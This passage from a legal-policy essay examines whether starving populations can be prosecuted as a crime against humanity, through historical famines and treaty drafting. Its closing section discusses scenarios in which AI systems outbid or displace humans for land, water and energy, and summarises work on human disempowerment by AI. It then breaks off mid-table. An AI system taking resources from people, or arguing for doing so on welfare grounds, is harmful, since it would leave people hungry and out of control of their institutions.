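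"Other inhumane acts" is the safest charge for both famines. It needs no special purpose, and it covers the millions who starved and lived.

### Bengal's priority classes

British officials in Bengal also ranked people by their usefulness, in this case to the war. Japan's conquest of Burma in 1942 ended imports of Burmese rice, and prices in Bengal began to rise. Employers feared that hungry workers would leave Calcutta's factories. In August 1942 the Bengal Chamber of Commerce, with the provincial government's approval, set up a scheme to supply food to "priority classes", which included workers in munitions, railways, mills and government offices.

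The scheme protected the people it covered, but everyone else had to compete with the government and large employers for what was left. Sen records that the wholesale price of rice rose from 13–14 rupees a maund (about 37 kilos) in December 1942 to 37 rupees by the following August. A farm labourer whose wages had not risen could buy little more than a third as much. Calcutta's own residents mostly escaped the famine, and most of the people who died on its streets had come from the villages.

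Estimates of the death toll differ because many deaths went unregistered and epidemics continued long after the worst hunger. In 1945 the official Famine Inquiry Commission estimated about 1.5 million deaths, which most later scholars think is too low. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated 2.1 million, Sen about 3 million, and the historian Paul Greenough 3.5 million or more.

The commission put much of the blame on the government of Bengal, and thought bold and well-planned measures could have largely prevented the disaster. The journalist Madhusree Mukerjee, in *Churchill's Secret War* (2010), blames the War Cabinet in London, which repeatedly refused or reduced India's requests for grain. Churchill's defenders answer that the Allies were severely short of ships and that substantial shipments eventually reached India.

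Scholars also dispute how much rice Bengal had. Sen calculated that the supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. Mark Tauger, a historian who also stresses natural causes for the Soviet famine, thinks that a fungal disease destroyed much more of the crop than the official figures show. In 2019 Vimal Mishra and colleagues reconstructed soil moisture in India back to 1870 and found that drought did not cause the Bengal famine. Their finding does not rule out the fungus or the cyclone that struck the coast in October 1942. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda accepts that there was a real shortage but still blames the authorities, because they would not divert food and ships from the war. This seems the most reasonable view, since a shortage makes the decision about who eats more important.

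No court has considered whether anyone committed a crime in the Bengal famine. A prosecutor could prove knowledge, at least for the second half of 1943. The provincial government never formally declared a famine, and its governor explained that it lacked the food for the relief that a declaration would require. An attack on civilians would be much harder to prove. Officials removed rice and boats from the coast, but elsewhere the poor lost access to food because prices rose, and no one searched their houses or closed the roads.

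The present war crime of starvation would not fit well either. The authorities removed rice and boats to deny them to an invading Japanese army, which Article 54 can allow a state to do on its own territory, and the priority scheme was not directed at any adversary.

### Maize for fuel

Prices can also move food away from poor people in peacetime and across borders. In the 2000s the United States and the European Union promoted biofuels to help farmers, reduce dependence on oil and cut greenhouse gas emissions. American ethanol plants used about a quarter of the country's 2007 maize crop and about 40% of its 2011 crop.

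Jean Ziegler, a Swiss sociologist who was then the UN's special rapporteur on the right to food, told journalists in October 2007 that turning food crops into fuel was "a crime against humanity". He wanted a five-year moratorium. In his report to the UN General Assembly that year, he estimated that filling a 50-litre tank with ethanol took about 200 kilos of maize, enough to feed a person for a year. That was too high, because a modern plant gets about 0.4 litres of ethanol from a kilo of maize. The tank therefore needs about 125 kilos, which is still enough to feed a person for more than seven months, though roughly a third of the grain comes back as animal feed.

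World food prices rose steeply until mid-2008, and people rioted over them in several countries. Economists gave very different estimates of how much biofuels had contributed:

- The Bush administration attributed 2% to 3% of the rise in global food prices to biofuels.
- Mark Rosegrant of the International Food Policy Research Institute estimated in 2008 that biofuel demand caused 30% of the increase in grain prices from 2000 to 2007.
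- Donald Mitchell, a World Bank economist, put the share at 70% to 75% for 2002 to 2008, including knock-on effects such as low stocks, speculation and export bans.
- A committee of the US National Research Council, reviewing the research in 2011, gave a range of 20% to 40% for 2007 to 2009.

The estimates differ partly because Mitchell counted the panic that followed the first price rises as an effect of biofuels, while the administration looked at food prices as a whole, in which grain is a small part. In 2010 two other World Bank authors, John Baffes and Tassos Haniotis, concluded that biofuels had mattered less than people first thought. Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker later estimated that the American ethanol mandate raised the world price of staple crops by about 20% to 30%. Good evidence supports a substantial effect, but Mitchell's figure is too high for biofuels alone.

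The effect on hunger is much less certain. In 2009 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that the number of undernourished people had passed one billion. In 2012 it revised its methods, and most of the apparent increase disappeared. Governments had shielded some people from world prices, and some poor farmers earned more for their crops.

No charge followed Ziegler's remark. A UN rapporteur can investigate and criticize but cannot prosecute, and the ICC would have had no jurisdiction over most of the relevant decisions because the United States is not a member. The case would have been even weaker on its merits. A prosecutor would need to identify people who died, show that they would have lived if prices had been lower, connect the higher prices to a particular official, and prove that the official was virtually certain the deaths would occur. The prosecutor would also need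 to show an attack on civilians, and no accepted reading of that term covers a fuel standard that raises the price of maize for everyone.

Ziegler's phrase has some force as a moral judgment, since governments continued to subsidize fuel for cars after experts had warned them about food prices. But the law on crimes against humanity was not written for harm caused through a world market, and Ziegler did not explain how it could apply.

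### Venezuela's referral over sanctions

In February 2020 Venezuela, a member of the ICC, asked the court's prosecutor to investigate American sanctions as crimes against humanity. It said the sanctions had cut off the money it used to buy food and medicine. The United States had barred Venezuela's government from American credit in 2017 and blocked most of its oil trade in 2019. Food and medicine were formally exempt, but banks and shipping companies often avoided Venezuelan business altogether.

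The main evidence of deaths is a 2019 estimate by the economists Mark Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs, who attributed more than 40,000 deaths in 2017–18 to the sanctions. They relied on a survey that showed a 31% rise in mortality, but the survey could not separate the effect of sanctions from that of Venezuela's own economic collapse. Output and food imports had been falling steeply for years before the financial sanctions began. The estimate is therefore too weak to prove a mass killing. The sanctions quite plausibly made a bad situation worse, as Alena Douhan, the UN's rapporteur on sanctions, concluded after visiting the country in 2021.

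Jurisdiction is less of an obstacle than it seems. In 2018 ICC judges ruled that the court can act even if only part of a crime takes place in a member state. That case concerned Rohingya driven from Myanmar into Bangladesh. Venezuela would need the judges to accept that the same reasoning applies when an order signed in Washington causes deaths in Caracas, which they have not decided.

An attack on civilians is harder to prove. American officials said they wanted to force President Nicolás Maduro from power. If they calculated that civilian hunger would help, the case would begin to resemble a siege without an army. If they expected the pressure to fall on the government, Venezuela would have to rely on evidence that they knew what was happening to the rest of the population, and it would still have to prove that the sanctions were a policy of attacking civilians.

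The referral led to a preliminary examination, in which the prosecutor decides whether there are grounds for a full investigation. At the end of 2024, almost five years later, the prosecutor had neither opened an investigation nor closed the file. A separate case, about the Venezuelan government's own repression of its opponents, moved faster. Other states referred it in 2018, and the prosecutor opened an investigation in 2021.

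### Land seizures in Cambodia

Complaints from Cambodia concern a more direct way of depriving people of subsistence, which is taking the land they farm. Since the 1990s the government has granted large areas to companies for sugar, rubber and other plantations, saying this would develop the economy and create jobs. Many families were already farming the land. In October 2014 the British lawyer Richard Rogers filed a complaint with the ICC on behalf of a group of Cambodians, accusing members of the ruling elite of crimes against humanity, including forcible transfer. In it, he estimated that land grabs had affected about 770,000 people since 2000.

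Forcible transfer means moving people by expulsion or other coercion from a place where they lawfully live. It suits these facts better than extermination, because a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone starved or that officials wanted them to. Police and soldiers evicted families and burned or bulldozed houses, so the coercion is easy to identify. The loss of farmland and forest could help show how serious the harm was.

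Proving an attack under a common policy would be harder. The complaint presented the evictions as part of a system through which the elite enriched itself and kept power. The defence could describe the same events as hundreds of separate land disputes, some over titles left unclear when the Khmer Rouge abolished private property. The best answer would be evidence that the same officials repeatedly approved concessions and sent troops to clear the land.

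In September 2016 the prosecutor's office published a case selection policy in which it promised to give particular consideration to crimes involving the illegal dispossession of land. The policy only helps the office choose among crimes that the Rome Statute already covers, though many newspapers reported it as a new power to prosecute land grabbing.

The policy did little for the complaint about the Cambodian evictions. In March 2021 human rights and environmental groups were still asking the prosecutor to open a preliminary examination, a stage that Venezuela's referral had reached within days. The court formally processes a referral from a member state, but it treats a private citizen's complaint only as information that the prosecutor may use. By the end of 2024 the prosecutor had not announced an examination of the evictions.

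## Proposals to make starvation a crime against humanity in its own right

The Rome Statute does not list starvation as a crime against humanity, so a prosecutor who believes that a government starved people in peacetime has to charge murder, extermination, persecution or "other inhumane acts". David Marcus proposed a separate crime of starvation in 2003. Governments could create one in a new treaty on crimes against humanity, which they plan to finish in 2029.

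### The draft treaty and its timetable

Genocide, torture and apartheid each have their own treaty, but no treaty covers crimes against humanity as a whole. *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel, 2026) traces the effort to write one back to a 2008 academic project. The International Law Commission, a UN body of experts that drafts treaties, took up the effort in 2014 and finished a draft in 2019.

Article 2 of the draft closely follows the Rome Statute's definition and does not list starvation, though the Commission never decided against including it. Sadat (2026) explains in *Introduction to the Work of the ABILA Study Group* that the Commission copied the statute for uniformity and did not consider proposals for additional crimes on their merits.

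The draft then stalled for five years. In December 2024 governments agreed to negotiate, in the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Conference of Plenipotentiaries* (2024), a resolution from which Russia dissociated itself. The timetable, with dates for the preparatory sessions from the United Nations' *Preparatory Committee* page, is:

- **19–30 January 2026:** a preparatory committee held its first session.
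- **30 April 2026:** the deadline for governments to file amendments.
- **12–15 April 2027:** the committee meets again to compile the draft and the amendments into one text, and to recommend rules of procedure.
- **Early 2028 and 2029:** the negotiating conference meets for three weeks each year, with a further session if necessary.

Starvation was among the additions that governments raised in January, according to Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026). It is hard to tell who supported it, because the detailed discussion took place in closed meetings. Governments had also agreed in advance that the chair would not summarize what they said, as Smyth notes in *Oral report of the Chair of the Working Group* (2026). The written amendments are therefore better evidence of their positions.

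### Three definitions of starvation

The ABILA study group published its definition in November 2025 and kept it in its consolidated text (ABILA Study Group, 2026). As a private group, it could not file amendments, because only governments could. Mexico and the State of Palestine jointly filed a definition, and Uruguay's *Draft amendments to the articles of the International Law Commission* contains another.

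| | ABILA | Mexico and State of Palestine | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Depriving people of objects indispensable to survival | Depriving civilians of such objects, destroying or removing them, denying access to them, or impeding relief | Attacking, destroying, removing or disabling such objects |
| Examples of objects | Food, safe water, and the systems that produce, maintain or distribute them | Food, medicine, shelter, farmland, livestock, water supplies, irrigation works | Food, water, medicines |
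| State of mind | Deprivation "calculated to deny" the objects' sustenance value, or expected to cause or worsen acute malnutrition | None stated; applies "whatever the motive" | A "specific purpose" of denying the objects to civilians, for any motive |
| War required? | No | No | No |
| Death required? | No | No | No |

Under all three proposals, the prosecutor would still have to prove that there was a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population and that the accused knew of it.

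The Commission's definition of extermination already mentions food and medicine. Mexico repeats that definition word for word, although *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery* (Raman, 2026) reports that Mexico also filed its own change to it. Uruguay proposes adding safe water and sanitation. The State of Palestine, in a separate filing, proposes adding safe water, shelter, forcible displacement and measures to prevent births. Naming water would mostly confirm what the existing definition can already cover, and none of these changes would help people who survive.

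### Purpose, motive and expected hunger

Mexico and Palestine took the phrase "whatever the motive" from Article 54 of Additional Protocol I but left out the specific purpose that the article also requires. Uruguay included both the motive clause and a purpose requirement.

Without it, the joint definition has no mental requirement of its own, and the draft treaty has no general rule like Article 30 of the Rome Statute to supply one. National courts would probably apply their own criminal law. In many civil law countries, ordinary intent includes *dolus eventualis*, which is close to recklessness. A ministry that diverted a river, hoping that the villages downstream would cope, could then be committing a crime in one country but not in another.

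ABILA offers two alternative tests. The first takes the word "calculated" from the definition of extermination, so the dispute over whether it means "intended" or "likely" applies here too. A prosecutor who proves that the deprivation was calculated to deny food would not have to show its effect. This would help in famine cases, where it is often impossible to trace particular deaths or illnesses to one policy.

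The second test asks whether the deprivation "would be expected" to cause or worsen acute malnutrition. ABILA says it wants the mental standard that criminal law ordinarily applies to foreseeable consequences, but the wording does not specify who must expect the malnutrition. A court could read it as a negligence standard, covering an official who did not know that people would go hungry but should have. It would be safer to require that the accused knew malnutrition would follow.

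The three ministers who voted to halve the dam workers' ration show how much the choice of words matters. Assume that the vote was part of an attack on civilians:

- The interior minister wanted the workers dead. He is guilty under ABILA's definition and the joint one, and probably under Uruguay's, since the government removed the rice and he wanted the workers to go without.
- The trade minister wanted foreign currency and knew that thousands would die. ABILA's definition and the joint one cover him. Uruguay's probably does not, because he would have exported the rice even if the workers had found other food.
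- The works minister thought that some workers might die if the harvest was late. He could not be convicted of murder or extermination at the ICC, but he could hardly doubt that people doing heavy labour on half a ration would become malnourished. ABILA's second test would cover him.

The works minister's legal position changes under the ABILA proposal because its test is malnutrition instead of death. An official can be unsure whether anyone will die and still be certain that people will go hungry.

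The definitions also differ in what they protect. ABILA's reference to systems clearly covers a pumping station, and a prosecutor could argue that it covers the banks that the Ethiopian government shut down in Tigray. ABILA's definition covers medicine less clearly, because withholding insulin does not cause malnutrition and "sustenance value" does not naturally describe what insulin does. The other two definitions name medicine. Uruguay's has a different gap, because a government that keeps its own grain warehouse locked has not obviously attacked, destroyed, removed or disabled anything.

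### Why ABILA wants a separate crime

ABILA first argues that the war crime of starvation cannot cover most of the world's hunger, because most acutely hungry people live outside armed conflict. This may no longer be true, since the UN Secretary-General attributed more than half of the hunger in 2025 to conflict. The argument holds even without a majority, because the war crime still leaves out well over 100 million people. The new crime could protect that many people, but the figure doesn't indicate how many cases there would be.

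The second argument is that the existing crimes against humanity leave out some victims of starvation, especially those who survive. Torture requires that the victim be in the accused's custody or control, and the people of a starving province usually are not. Persecution does not cover them either if a government starves everyone alike.

The American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA) concedes that the category of "other inhumane acts" can cover people who survive starvation. But it argues that listing starvation as a separate crime would make prosecutors and judges less hesitant, make clear to officials what the law forbids, and recognize a distinct wrong. Hunger does the most harm to those least able to compete for food, including children, who may suffer stunting and lasting cognitive damage.

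Israel's 1950 statute for punishing Nazis and their collaborators is a precedent in national law because it listed starvation as a crime against humanity. That listing supported part of Adolf Eichmann's conviction in 1961. The judges made findings about how little food the Germans had allowed in the Warsaw and Vilna ghettos.

### Overlap and breadth

A new crime may add little if courts can already punish starvation under other charges. The ICC's judges relied on existing crimes when they issued the Gaza warrants, as did the UN commission on North Korea. But the new treaty might not include the most useful of these charges, "other inhumane acts". *Crimes against humanity* (2024), from the UN General Assembly's legal committee (the Sixth Committee), reports that several governments worried in the 2023 and 2024 debates that the phrase was too vague to satisfy the rule that there is no crime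 without law. Raman reports that China and Brazil have since filed amendments aimed at that provision. If the conference deleted it and did not add starvation, the treaty would have no general charge for the suffering of survivors.

Many governments also want to keep the Rome Statute's definition because courts have tested it and parliaments have copied it into national law. With two definitions, an act could be a crime against humanity in a national court but not at the ICC, a problem lawyers call fragmentation. The problem is real but modest here, since the draft treaty already lets states adopt broader definitions in their own law.

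The risk of criminalizing ordinary policy is more serious. Adding starvation to the list would also widen the meaning of "attack", because an attack consists of listed acts. Starvation alone currently counts as an attack only if it amounts to murder, extermination or another listed crime. Under the joint definition, repeatedly depriving people of food might be enough.

A definition that relies entirely on the word "attack" to separate criminal starvation from other policies that cause hunger leaves too much to the judges. If a government ended a bread subsidy to satisfy its creditors, knowing that the poorest families would eat less, judges would probably say that its policy was to save money, not to attack anyone. But Soviet officials could have made a similar argument about taking the Kazakh herds to feed the cities.

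ABILA's second test handles subsidy cuts better than the joint definition does, because it requires expected acute malnutrition. Most cuts would not meet that requirement. Calling a cut ordinary policy would be less convincing if the government's own advisers had warned that it would leave children acutely malnourished and the government went ahead without any relief. Uruguay's definition would best protect finance ministers from prosecution, but it would probably not cover the Kazakh famine, since the Politburo's purpose was to get meat, not to deprive the herders of it.

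Governments that use sanctions also have reason to fear a starvation crime that doesn't require proof of purpose, because it could help opponents argue, as Venezuela did in 2020, that sanctions are crimes against humanity. Russia has suggested adding "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions imposed without the UN, to the list of crimes.

### Where governments stand

Most governments that have spoken want a treaty on crimes against humanity. Only 10 of 127 statements in the Sixth Committee in October 2025 opposed one, according to Just Security. Wetzel reports that speakers for more than 80 states took part in the next debate, in October 2026. Far fewer states have taken a public position on starvation.

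Palestine has been the most explicit supporter. Loureen Sayej told the January session that the Rome Statute's definition was "the 'floor' not the 'ceiling'" and named starvation among the possible additions (*Statement by Loureen Sayej*, 2026).

Germany has become more open to adding crimes to the treaty. In 2019 it said the treaty could succeed only if it followed the Rome Statute's language (Talmon 2019), and in January 2026 it still appeared to resist new crimes. By the April deadline, however, it had proposed two, slave trade and forced marriage, so it can no longer object to every addition on principle. It still wants the Rome Statute's definition as the basis and did not propose adding starvation.

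Liechtenstein stressed in January that the statute's definition was well tested, but was open to examining proposals. In April 2024 the European Union defended modelling the treaty on the statute, according to UN Sixth Committee records, and Jordan told the committee it also supported this approach.

Some governments argue that crimes against humanity must have a connection with armed conflict. If their view prevailed, a new starvation crime would lose much of its purpose. The Commission's draft requires no such connection, and Mexico has proposed stating in the first article that the treaty applies in peace as well as in war.

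The compiled text will include governments' proposals whether or not they have wide support, so the inclusion of starvation in 2027 will be little evidence of support for it. Forced marriage has a better chance of being added. Germany, the United Kingdom, Poland, Brazil and others have proposed it in some form, and international courts have already convicted people for it. The General Assembly told the conference to make every effort to reach agreement by consensus. If that fails and delegates cannot vote, a few governments could block any addition.

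### National courts would do the work

The treaty would require each state that joined to make crimes against humanity an offence in its own law and to be able to try those committed on its territory or by its nationals. If a suspect from elsewhere was found on its territory, the state would have to extradite him, surrender him to an international court, or send the case to its own prosecutors. The treaty would not create a court of its own.

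Suppose a minister starves a province, loses power and moves abroad. If starvation were on the treaty's list of crimes, the country he moved to could not ignore the case. It also could not refuse to extradite him solely because his offence was political, as a minister could readily argue about a food policy. The treaty would do much less about a minister still in office at home, because his own country's prosecutors are unlikely to charge him. Russia also wants the treaty to affirm the immunity of state officials, which could protect him when he travels.

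Raman thinks this reliance on national courts explains why governments have been so willing to add new crimes, since each one mainly gives more power to their own prosecutors. Fewer governments were willing to create a body that could examine their conduct. Raman counts two proposals for such a body, from Portugal and the Nordic countries, but Mexico also drafted one. The Mexican committee would advise governments on preventing and punishing crimes against humanity, and would keep its recommendations confidential unless the government concerned asked it to publish them.

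A new treaty would not change which crimes the ICC can try. The court applies the Rome Statute, whose list of crimes against humanity changes only if ICC members amend it, as they amended the list of war crimes in 2019. A state could join the new treaty without joining the court or taking on any obligations towards it. If the state hosting the fugitive minister surrendered him to the ICC, prosecutors would still have to charge him with extermination, other inhumane acts or another crime already in the statute.

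## How resources could pass from people to AI systems

Soviet planners took grain from peasants to feed factory workers, and American ethanol plants bought maize to make fuel for cars. AI systems could one day compete with people for land, water and energy. Some philosophers think these systems might have the stronger moral claim to such resources, because a digital mind could get far more welfare than a human from the same amount of electricity.

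Today's data centres use too few resources to cause a famine. A future transfer of resources to AI systems that was large enough to cause one could still be hard to prosecute, because it might happen slowly, through ordinary purchases, or for reasons that officials believed were good.

### Minds that gain more from less

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined "utility monsters" that always gain more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most total welfare. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could eventually build super-beneficiaries.

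"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways digital minds could gain more well-being than people from the same resources. The simplest is that they could need fewer resources to live. In the paper's example, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Software is also easy to copy, so a few digital minds could become billions within a human lifetime. On fast hardware, one mind might experience thousands of years in a single calendar year.

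Other ways depend on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, digital minds could be free of the boredom that reduces human enjoyment. They might also feel pleasures as intense as our worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain stronger than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end a life, while no single meal matters as much. If welfare is getting what one wants, a designer could create a mind whose only desire is for a particular red button to be pressed once.

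Shulman and Bostrom argue that with nine possible ways, at least one is likely to work. But all nine require a digital mind to have welfare, and whether any AI system does is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and note that under some theories, even agents that are not conscious have moral status.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that the paper confuses one being's large gain with the combined gains of many. Easy copying produces a large population, but it does not make any single copy a super-beneficiary. This distinction doesn't matter to a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, but it does to anyone who thinks that small benefits to a million minds cannot justify letting one person starve.

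### From total welfare to human extinction

If an AI system gains 120 times as much welfare as a person from each unit of energy, a simple utilitarian calculation favours giving every unit to the AI system. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a simple utilitarian would transfer everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this. Under many moral theories, people have no duty to give away everything they own, and governments may not take it from them for this purpose. But they warn that ordinary principles of equality could also leave people without enough to live on.

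Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on a basic income of $10,000 for each of its 10 million people. If 990 million digital minds qualify on equal terms, the same budget gives everyone $100 a year. No person could live on that, though a digital mind might. The digital minds could also outvote the humans on any proposal to change the rules.

Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. By utilitarian standards, this is almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They think it could also be at least 90% as desirable for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world enormously richer.

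The compromise works for humans only after that growth. Total resources would have to be 10,000 times larger before 0.01% of them equalled everything that exists now. If a government applied the same split to today's food supply, a person who now has 2,400 kcal a day would get about 0.24 kcal. The argument therefore doesn't support taking food from people now in the hope of abundance later.

Shulman and Bostrom also want institutions that protect humans permanently, even when digital minds outnumber them. They discuss designing digital minds to support human property rights, and limiting how fast digital minds can reproduce, just as societies would probably limit human births if anyone could have a baby every few minutes. They warn that privileges for humans could resemble past doctrines of racial supremacy, and they leave open how to make the compromise last.

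### A government decision

A government could transfer resources directly. It might close irrigation canals to supply cooling water to power stations, take over farms for solar panels, or cut off households before data centres when electricity runs short. If it does this because the AI systems would gain more welfare than people would lose, the policy is a welfare-justified diversion.

This could happen even if the government is wrong about AI welfare. The farmers lose the same water whether ministers sincerely accept the argument or use it to defend a policy they wanted for money or military power.

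### Markets that outbid people

People could also lose access to resources without anyone confiscating them. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2017), describes a race for scarce resources between humans and self-directed AI systems that humans do not, or cannot, own. The paper compares how efficiently humans and AI systems produce goods and how efficiently they use those goods to make more of their own kind. AI systems improve quickly at both, while a human body needs roughly as much food as it always did.

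At first, most people gain, because AI systems make goods cheaper and mainly need materials that people don't eat, such as silicon. Later, as the systems multiply, they compete with people for resources in fixed supply, such as land and energy, and prices rise. Wages fall at the same time because AI systems can do people's jobs. The same reasoning would apply to water wherever users have to bid for it.

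This resembles the loss of "entitlement" that Amartya Sen described, in which food is available but people cannot afford it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which the spread of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford basic needs, and classifies the risk as unintentional.

Korinek and Stiglitz think the population could decline without starvation, because people facing high prices might have fewer children over generations.

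They also think governments could prevent it. Humans start out owning the land, and its owners get richer as its price rises. A government can tax those gains and share them out without reducing the supply of land. It could also stop people from selling their land to AI systems, give people permanent rights to a certain amount of energy, or pay them an income that rises with resource prices. Owners would be tempted to sell, since AI systems could offer more than other humans could. The protections would also fail if AI systems became powerful enough to ignore property rights.

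### Institutions that no longer need people

Whether a government would adopt such protections depends partly on whether it still needs its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they cannot function without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. If people go hungry, firms lose workers and customers, and governments lose taxpayers and soldiers and risk revolt.

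AI could weaken each of these incentives. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits and machines did most police work, a government could neglect its population without losing much. Firms might stop making goods that use a lot of resources, such as food and housing, if AI customers were more profitable. People might have unlimited cheap entertainment but be unable to afford enough to eat.

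Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this from a milder outcome in which people stay prosperous but lose their influence over the economy and the state. Competition could produce either outcome without a conspiracy. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that regulates AI strictly may fall behind its rivals.

Taxing and redistributing the gains, as Korinek and Stiglitz propose, would help, but it would also make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The comparison supports their point about political influence better than their fears about subsistence, because a government that doesn't need its citizens may still choose to provide for them. Kuwait and Qatar have done so generously without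 needing to tax their citizens' incomes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share the assumption that AI progress will be uninterrupted. That assumption has held so far, but AI progress alone does not show that governments would let their populations go hungry.

### What data centres use now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*, a news report on a UN University study, puts AI's share at a fifth of data centres' electricity, or roughly 0.3% of the world's.

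The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, a share that its *Energy demand from AI* describes as limited. If data centres' consumption kept doubling every five years, it would not equal the world's current electricity use until the mid-2050s. AI's electricity use could grow faster, since consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

Estimates of data centres' water use differ about twentyfold because researchers count different things. The consultancy Rystad Energy counts only cooling water, and estimates that data centres used 222 billion litres in 2025 (reported in Down To Earth, *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030*). In *Tech Thirst*, Rystad's analysts Le and Selvaraju expect between 388 and 644 billion litres in 2030, depending on how much operators do to save water.

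The UN University study *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) also counts the water and land used to produce the electricity. By this broader measure, data centres used 4.5 trillion litres of water in 2025. The study's press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), projects 9.3 trillion litres in 2030 and a land footprint of more than 14,500 square kilometres.

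According to the press release, 9.3 trillion litres would meet the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa. That is about 20 litres per person per day, excluding the much larger amount needed to grow food. Data centres would not necessarily take this water from those people. Farms, factories and households withdraw roughly 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water a year, so data centres' projected use in 2030 is only about 0.2% of the total. Their projected land footprint equals less than 0.1% of the world's cropland area.

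Data centres would have to grow about a hundredfold beyond the 2030 projection before their water footprint reached a quarter of current withdrawals. They are a long way from threatening the world's food supply, but they can already strain local supplies of water and electricity. In Ireland they used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households, and the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028. In Querétaro, Mexico, data centres are drawing on water supplies during prolonged droughts. UNRIC also mentions the 2023 drought in Uruguay, when Montevideo's tap water became unsafe to drink, but the water-intensive data centre there was still only planned and did not cause the shortage.

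The companies building data centres also have the money to outbid other users. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected this to rise by another 75% in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the world spends on oil and gas production. More demand for electricity can lower its price when power plants and grids are underused, because more customers share their cost, but the IEA warns that prices could rise where supply is already tight.

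### An invented example

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, the food supply initially averages 2,400 kcal per person a day, and people need an average of 2,100 kcal. The poorest fifth of the population, two million people, starts with 2,150 kcal a day. Each year, AI systems take over more of the land, irrigation water and energy that produced the food. Imports do not replace what is lost, and the food supply per person falls by 2% a year.

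| Year | National average (kcal a day) | Poorest fifth (kcal a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 | 2,150 |
| 1 | 2,352 | 2,107 |
| 2 | 2,305 | 2,065 |
| 5 | 2,169 | 1,943 |
| 6 | 2,126 | 1,905 |
| 7 | 2,084 | 1,866 |

The first year's loss is 48 kcal per person per day, less than a slice of bread. The poorest fifth nevertheless fall below 2,100 kcal in year 2. The national average stays above that level until year 7, so a minister who looks only at the average would miss the shortage for five years.

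The example assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of their food. In a market, richer households would probably pay more and keep eating as before. If all of the first year's loss fell on the poorest fifth, they would each lose 240 kcal and drop to 1,910.

People would not start to die as soon as they fell below 2,100 kcal. The figure is an average, and a small adult needs less than a large one doing heavy work. But some households in the poorest fifth would have much less than their group's average, and deaths among them would rise if the decline continued.

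### Four variants

The same loss of food could come about in different ways:

- Variant A is market drift. Companies running AI systems buy farmland, water and electricity at market prices. Nobody plans or wants a food shortage, and no single purchase is large enough to cause one.
- Variant B is a government policy continued after clear warnings. Ministers move land and water to AI systems because they believe this will increase total welfare. In year 5 the health ministry reports that hunger is killing people in the poorest fifth, and that thousands more will die if the transfers continue. The ministers accept the forecast and carry on, though they would be glad if people found food elsewhere.
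- Variant C is a policy meant to shrink the population. The ministers make the same transfers, but they want people to die, because each human uses energy that could sustain many digital minds. If everyone found other food, they would consider the policy a failure.
- Variant D takes place during a war. An army surrounds an enemy-held district, stops food deliveries, and diverts the district's water and electricity to data centres elsewhere. The commander knows that the civilians inside have no other supply. The government says that AI systems will gain more from these resources, but it also expects the shortages to make the district surrender. Supplies there run out within weeks, even though the national average barely changes.

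## Would the law reach slow diversion to AI systems?

The law would clearly reach variant D, the wartime siege, and probably variant C, in which ministers want people to die. It would not reach the market drift of variant A. Variant B is the hard case, because the ministers know that people are dying but are not trying to kill them.

No court has tried anyone for moving food, land, water or energy from people to AI systems, so any conclusion about the four variants has to be inferred from the Rome Statute and from cases on other subjects. Scholars such as Luciano, writing about grain, have asked whether an economic policy can be an attack on civilians. The nearest official text is the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025). In it, prosecutors considered AI as a tool for committing crimes, autonomous systems whose effects nobody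 foresaw, and machines that might reach "a level of sentience, even personhood". They concluded only that the usual principles would apply, including proof of the accused's state of mind. According to Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes*, the final policy, published in December 2025, shows that the statute is technology-neutral.

Assuming that a court has jurisdiction, the likely results are:

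| Crime | A: market drift | B: policy continued after warnings | C: policy meant to shrink the population | D: wartime siege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crime of starvation | No: there is no war | No: there is no war | No: there is no war | Yes: the army starves civilians to win |
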